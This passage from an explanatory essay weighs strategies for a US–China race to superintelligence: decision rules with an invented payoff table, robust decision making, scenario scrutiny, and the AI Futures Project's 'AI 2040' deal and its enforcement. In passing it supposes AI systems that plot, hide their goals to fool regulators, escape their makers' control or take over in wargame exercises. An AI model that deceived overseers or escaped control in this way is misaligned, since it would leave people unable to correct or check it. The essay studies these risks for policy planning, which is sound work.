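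The question about China's developers is even more lopsided, because a secret merger would count as a no. If the planner thinks China has a 30% chance of racing and, if it races, a 20% chance of announcing such a merger, a no should barely change her estimate. She would learn more from a second question about something harder to hide, such as the electricity supply of China's largest data centres.

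A badly chosen measure can also give the wrong answer to a good question. The AI Futures Project used a survey to grade its prediction about public attention to AI. The survey showed no increase, although the group thinks people plainly pay more attention than they did a year ago. Tests of AI also stop being useful once the best models solve nearly every task, because the scores no longer show how fast the models are improving. Whoever writes the three questions should therefore decide in advance who will settle disputes and what will replace the Epoch index if it stops working before the end of 2027.

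## How is a strategy chosen when several outcomes are possible?

Governments have to choose a strategy without knowing how the race will end. Forecasters may know more by the end of 2027 about which scenarios are likely, but governments are already deciding how many chips can be sold abroad and how fast their companies may develop AI. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under this uncertainty, and a government might race under one rule and halt under another.

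### Three rules, three answers

In an invented example, a government whose companies lead in AI can race for superintelligence at full speed, hedge by going more slowly and spending heavily on safety and defence, or halt development together with its rivals. It considers three possible worlds. In two of them, the first country to build superintelligence gains the entire advantage, and then either keeps control of the system or loses it. In the third, rivals quickly copy every breakthrough.

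| Strategy | Winner takes all and keeps control | Winner takes all and loses control | Rivals copy quickly | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Hedge | 55 | 40 | 70 | 58 | 40 | 45 |
| Halt | 45 | 65 | 45 | 47 | 45 | 55 |

Expected value is the average payoff, weighted by how likely each world is. The government gives the three worlds probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, in the order of the table. Racing then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 = 75, well above those of the other two strategies.

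A government that doesn't trust its probabilities might compare strategies only by their worst possible results. These are 0 for racing, 40 for hedging and 45 for halting, so it would halt.

A government could also try to limit its regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. If the winner loses control, halting brings 65 and racing brings 0, so racing has a regret of 65. If the winner keeps control, racing brings 100, so the regret is 45 for hedging and 55 for halting. Hedging is the best choice under this rule because its regret is never more than 45.

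The strategy with the highest expected value depends on the probabilities assigned to the outcomes. If the chance that rivals copy quickly stays at 30%, racing is best until the government's estimate of the chance of losing control reaches 30%. Hedging is then best up to about 41%, and halting above that. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by more than the gap between these thresholds. The median AI expert in the 2022 survey gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, whereas Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions.

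The payoffs are just as debatable. Many people would score human extinction far below 0 on a scale where winning the race is worth 100. If racing and then losing control were worth −200, and nothing else changed, the expected value of racing would fall to 55, and hedging would be better even at a 10% risk.

Looking only at the worst case avoids the argument about probabilities, but it has a serious drawback, because the government would halt even if the chance of losing control were one in a million.

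A stranger flaw of the regret rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose an adviser adds the option of destroying all advanced chips, with payoffs of 10, 100 and 10. It is a poor choice under all three rules. But a payoff of 100 is now possible in the world where the winner would lose control, so the largest regret from hedging rises to 60, while the largest regret from halting stays at 55. Under the regret rule, the government should now halt, although the payoffs from hedging and halting have not changed.

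If the government could find out which world it was in before choosing, it could always pick the best strategy. The expected value would then be 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 65 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5, which is 12.5 points more than racing. It can therefore be worth giving up some speed to keep options open until the evidence improves.

### Strategies that hold up in many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a method for choosing a strategy when the future is uncertain, which planners now call robust decision making. Analysts start with a strategy and have a computer test it in thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors. They look for the futures in which it does badly, work out what those have in common, change the strategy and test it again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well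 in almost all of these futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

The book's main example was economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Fixed strategies failed in many of the futures. A strategy that set targets for pollution, but relaxed them if they became too expensive, did better because it adapted to events.

In the invented example, each strategy has the highest expected value in about a third of the possible ways to divide 100% among the three worlds, so it would be unwise to rely on any one set of probabilities. Hedging is at most 45 points behind the best strategy, compared with 55 for halting and 65 for racing. Hedging does worst when the winner is almost certain to keep control, so an analyst might add a plan to speed up if tests show that people can control superintelligence. That plan would help only if the tests were reliable.

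Robust decision making also needs a model that can calculate what happens in each future, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a race to superintelligence. Sytsma's simulated economies show how such a model could help. In them, cutting off a leader's chips nearly always worked without an intelligence explosion, but seldom with one. An analyst would conclude that the policy usually fails if there is an intelligence explosion, and would look for something to add to it. But a computer can only vary the uncertainties that someone has put into the model. Sytsma left out wars, so running more simulations would not show that cutting off chips might start one.

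Sullivan and Feldman also recommend policies that would work across their eight worlds. Judging by what they expect in each world, strict chip controls may not qualify, because their value depends on how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. Stronger defences against hacking and engineered diseases are better candidates. They matter most where superintelligence spreads quickly but would be useful in any world with capable AI, as would safety research and officials who can judge for themselves what a new model can do. These policies are fairly uncontroversial, but they leave open the hardest decision, whether to slow down.

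Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is a more complete attempt at a robust strategy. During the Cold War, a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to gain similar security in AI by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals introduce them. Their priorities are to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

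Rideout is a good answer to rivals who might attack or pull ahead. Relatively little of the effort would be wasted if AGI turned out to be far away, because data centres need protection from hackers anyway. The strategy is weaker against an American system that escapes its makers' control, because it gives them no extra time to make the system safe. It therefore suits planners who think the main danger is other countries. Those who worry more about the technology itself need some way to slow it down, which is much harder to arrange.

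### Scenario scrutiny

A strategy can look good in a table and be impossible to carry out. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, proposes a test for this: write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Scenario planning explores many futures, but scenario scrutiny tests one plan. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether all the actors are already doing what serves them best. The group expects the test to expose six kinds of weakness:

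- Empty appeals to good values, or "applause lights". Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may not have thought about who would build it or where.
- Bad analogies. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs they retrain for.
- Unexamined consequences. People who want to beat China to AGI often can't say what the United States should do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese projects, sell AGI to Beijing, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up.
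- Optimistic assumptions, especially about people who ignore their own incentives. Countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of a treaty.
- Inconsistencies. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in its next scenario, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop it.
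- Missing what matters most. Legal liability might discourage a company from selling a risky product. It doesn't help much when the company suspects its best AI of plotting and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

The group admits that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. A busy official can take in a list of principles faster than a long narrative. Writers may also become more confident without working through the parts they don't understand. The group thinks the greatest danger may be anchoring on a single scenario, so it wants policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios.

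The question about incentives also has a weakness, because a plan that depends on leaders acting sensibly may pass this test and still fail in practice. A reader commented under the post that President Trump's tariffs and export controls often seem to follow whims rather than national interests.

Passing this test is weak evidence for a policy, because a skilful writer can make almost any policy succeed in at least one story. The AI Futures Project treats it as a minimum requirement, like asking a construction firm for a blueprint before considering its bid. For more modest proposals, it suggests asking how much the writer had to change the story before the proposal made a difference.

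### The deal in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan by Thomas Larsen and five co-writers that the group had tested in this way. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

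Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal rests on four principles. The signatories ban intelligence explosions, so AI still improves but at a more ordinary pace. Developers publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, and anyone can follow activity in their research data centres in real time. This openness lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

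Developers don't publish the models' weights, because terrorists could then remove the safeguards. Customers' conversations also stay private.

In the scenario, work on more advanced AI stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. It stops again later in the 2030s, when AI matches top human experts and people aren't sure they could control anything stronger. Between the two pauses, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend, a regular payment funded by the growth.

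The United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing its research. It would keep its lead in computing power, which the deal in the scenario helps protect. Kokotajlo thinks the sacrifice is smaller than it looks because Chinese spies are probably getting many of the secrets already. He isn't attached to the exact terms and expects negotiators to trade concessions.

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders won't want a deal with the United States over AI as long as they believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI, or realised that a shortage of chips would keep them behind. He guesses that the United States would be the less willing side, because the country in the lead is easily persuaded that things are going well. In the scenario, however, American politicians become alarmed in time. Kokotajlo cites the alliance between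 the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War as proof that rivals can suddenly start cooperating. But those two countries became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and an AI disaster that frightened both governments as much might come too late to be useful.

Checking compliance seems more manageable. The group estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could begin by confirming that the machines are switched off, which needs no new technology but would cost a great deal in lost business. Special equipment could instead let existing data centres serve customers while preventing large training runs. Kokotajlo expects developing and making the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

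Smuggling is a less obvious obstacle to a deal. If Chinese companies have bought chips illegally, their own government may not know where all the chips are. Even if it wanted a deal and honestly reported every chip it knew of, it might be unable to satisfy the Americans. Kokotajlo therefore favors the US either enforcing its export controls properly or repealing them.

A government could still hide a small project. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project with 1% of the chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big open projects could do it in a few months, so an unrestrained race would be even more dangerous than people think. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would work. If a little computing power is enough, both the race and the deal may end badly. Publishing research increases the risk from a secret project, which could use every improvement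 that the open ones discover.

### Plans A, B, C, D and S

The deal is Plan A. The group contrasts it with four other strategies that an American president might choose around 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Agreement with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D, for "default" or "do nothing" | Lets companies race as fast as they can and puts AI in charge of research, weapons and factories | No |
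| C, "burn the lead" | Adds safeguards, but only as many as it can afford without falling behind China | No |
| B | Does the same as in Plan C, and also sabotages Chinese AI to gain time | No |
| A | Slows down for about ten years, with open research and mutual checks | Yes |
| S, "shut it all down" | Stops developing more advanced AI | Yes |

Kokotajlo compares the plans by how well they deal with five dangers, listed in order of importance: losing control of AI, a few people gaining too much power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists or criminals. Plan D leaves all five to luck. Plan C gains a few months, but he thinks making a superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. Plan B may gain more time, but its use of sabotage makes a war more likely.

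Plan A gives researchers about a decade. AI systems as capable as human experts would do much of the safety research, and the two governments could extend the pause if the research went badly. Even so, Kokotajlo compares Plan A, with its roughly 15% chance of catastrophe, to Russian roulette. A post announcing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

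The comparison is slightly uneven. The group tells Plan A's story at length and has it succeed, while the other plans get short scenarios. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Much of the difference between the plans therefore comes from whether Americans are willing to accept foreign inspectors. Plan C would look much better in a story where making AI safe turned out to be easy. The group thinks that unlikely, but a planner looking for a robust strategy would want to see that story too.

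The group has tried Plan A in about ten of its roughly 100 exercises. These began with the United States and China already agreeing in principle, and on average they ended much better than the others. They can't show how likely such an agreement is, because the organisers assumed it. Most of the other exercises began a few months before AI took over AI research. Governments in those exercises quite often agreed to a shutdown, but usually after an AI had already escaped.

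Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician promises to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. Even people who would never support the plan can reasonably use it this way.

### What if the deal collapses?

Deals between rivals often fail, and a failed slowdown could be worse than none. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by 80,000 Hours, the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold between 2029 and 2033. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal collapsed in 2033.

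The group's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could seize them without attacking its rival's homeland. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance, but in Plan A both countries agree beforehand to make their data centres easy to destroy.

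Each side would have to be willing to carry out the threat and lose its own data centres in return. Suppose a country rates the harm from losing its data centres at 20 points and the harm from defeat by a rival with superintelligence at 100. If carrying out the threat is sure to prevent that defeat, the country should do it once it thinks the chance of defeat is above 20%. But if its economy later depends so heavily on AI that the harm from losing its data centres rises to 60, it should tolerate a risk of up to 60%. The threat weakens as the deal makes everyone richer, and a government planning to cheat would know this.

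Kokotajlo accepts that the consequences of destroying data centres would be severe, and says they should be, because otherwise countries would threaten to do it over tariffs. If a country races ahead and nobody retaliates, he thinks the others have probably judged the danger to be fairly small after several years of studying open research. That would still be better than today's race. This reply works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and an AI that hides its goals could fool every regulator at once. Kokotajlo considers mistakes by regulators the plan's most likely cause of failure.

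Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggests limiting new data centres and letting algorithms improve instead. If the deal failed, the countries would need time to build more chips before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on a new kind of AI than on a larger version of a familiar one. With spare computing power, developers can also choose a safer design that needs ten times as much of it.

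Davidson's version seems better if the deal is likely to break down and governments would hesitate to destroy their own data centres. The group's version is better if new algorithms are the main source of danger and each side would carry out its threat.

### Would a longer shutdown be safer?

People who fear superintelligence most may see little point in building it in the next few decades. A commenter under the forum post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls it abhorrent to hand the world over to AI in little more than ten years, and argues that public opinion is already moving towards a full shutdown. A shutdown, as in Plan S, would also spare regulators from deciding which new systems are safe.

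*Executive summary*, an outsider's account of the scenario, gives two reasons why the scenario's writers prefer Plan A to Plan S, a total halt. First, they expect a halt to break down within years or decades, after which the race would start again, perhaps when relations between the powers were worse. Second, a halt can't stop every secret project, and even a very slow one might eventually overtake the halted open projects. Under Plan A, the open projects keep improving, so they can stay ahead of a secret one.

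The chance that a halt collapses can determine which strategy is better, even for someone who is very worried about losing control. In the invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the winner loses control, a 20% chance that the winner keeps control and a 30% chance of quick copying. Halting then has an expected value of 55 and hedging 52. If a halt that collapses is worth 0 instead of 65 in the world where the winner loses control, hedging is better once the chance of a collapse exceeds about 9%, provided that the hedge holds. The hedge could collapse too, and a failed Plan A would leave the world with better algorithms and, unless somebody destroyed them, many more chips.

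In a couple of the group's exercises, the countries limited computing power so strictly that researchers made little progress on safety for several years. A new American government then lifted the limits, and AI took over. This illustrates how a halt can waste time, but a couple of games run by people who already prefer Plan A aren't enough to estimate how often that would happen. A shutdown that also funded safety research on existing models might waste less time.

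Kokotajlo says he would move towards Plan S if he became convinced that stable agreements could last for decades. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* similarly tells critics who want to go more slowly that slower would be better if it were achievable. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long governments can keep an agreement. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone in Washington knows what will be politically possible a few years from now.

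### Who would hold power under the deal?

Plan A would give governments a lot of power. They could decide which algorithms are safe and how much computing power companies may use for each purpose. A president who wanted to become a dictator might find these powers useful, and someone who thinks AI will be easy to control might consider this a greater danger than losing control of AI.

Kokotajlo replies that the plan does more to prevent dictatorship than to help it. Each country supervises its own companies, and the others can see what they are doing, so there is no world regulator. Without an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead doesn't gain enough to take over the world. Open research also makes it hard to give an AI secret loyalties or train it to nudge voters towards one candidate. He adds that a shutdown might protect against concentrated power even better.

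These are good answers to the danger that one company or country will leave the rest behind, but they are less convincing about what a government might do to its own people. In one of the Plan A exercises, researchers succeeded in making AI safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Other countries and many Americans tried to stop them and apparently failed. Citizens can know how their government trains its AI and still be unable to do anything about it, especially if few of them have jobs and the army consists mostly of robots.

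A reader who commented on the group's announcement thinks the scenario also underestimates how likely governments are to take over AI companies. If politicians believed that superintelligence was as dangerous as the group says, they would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. Taking over unpopular AI companies might also win votes, and the Defense Production Act could provide a legal basis. The government would then own the systems it was supposed to regulate, and the dozens of competing companies that the plan relies on to spread power might never appear.

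### Starting without a deal

The researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than rivalry with China does, and Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to match it. China would be more likely to take an American proposal seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices. Starting early would also be safer, because Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have taken over AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario begins.

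He suggests that leading companies use only 20% of their computing power for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and leave the other 80% for customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Inspectors would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing, and customers might pay less because more computing power would be available to them.

Kokotajlo expects that a limit on American developers would let China catch up only a little, if at all, because Chinese developers get so many of their ideas from American ones. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers mainly follow US work. If China has its own route to general intelligence, or starts spending far more, the limit would reduce the American lead by more than he expects.

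A limit like this is easy to reverse, and it would gain some time for safety research even if China never agreed to a deal. The government could also develop inspection equipment in advance. This would waste a few billion dollars if no deal ever came, but if both countries suddenly wanted a deal after an accident, having the equipment ready could save the 6 to 18 months that Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme to build it would take.
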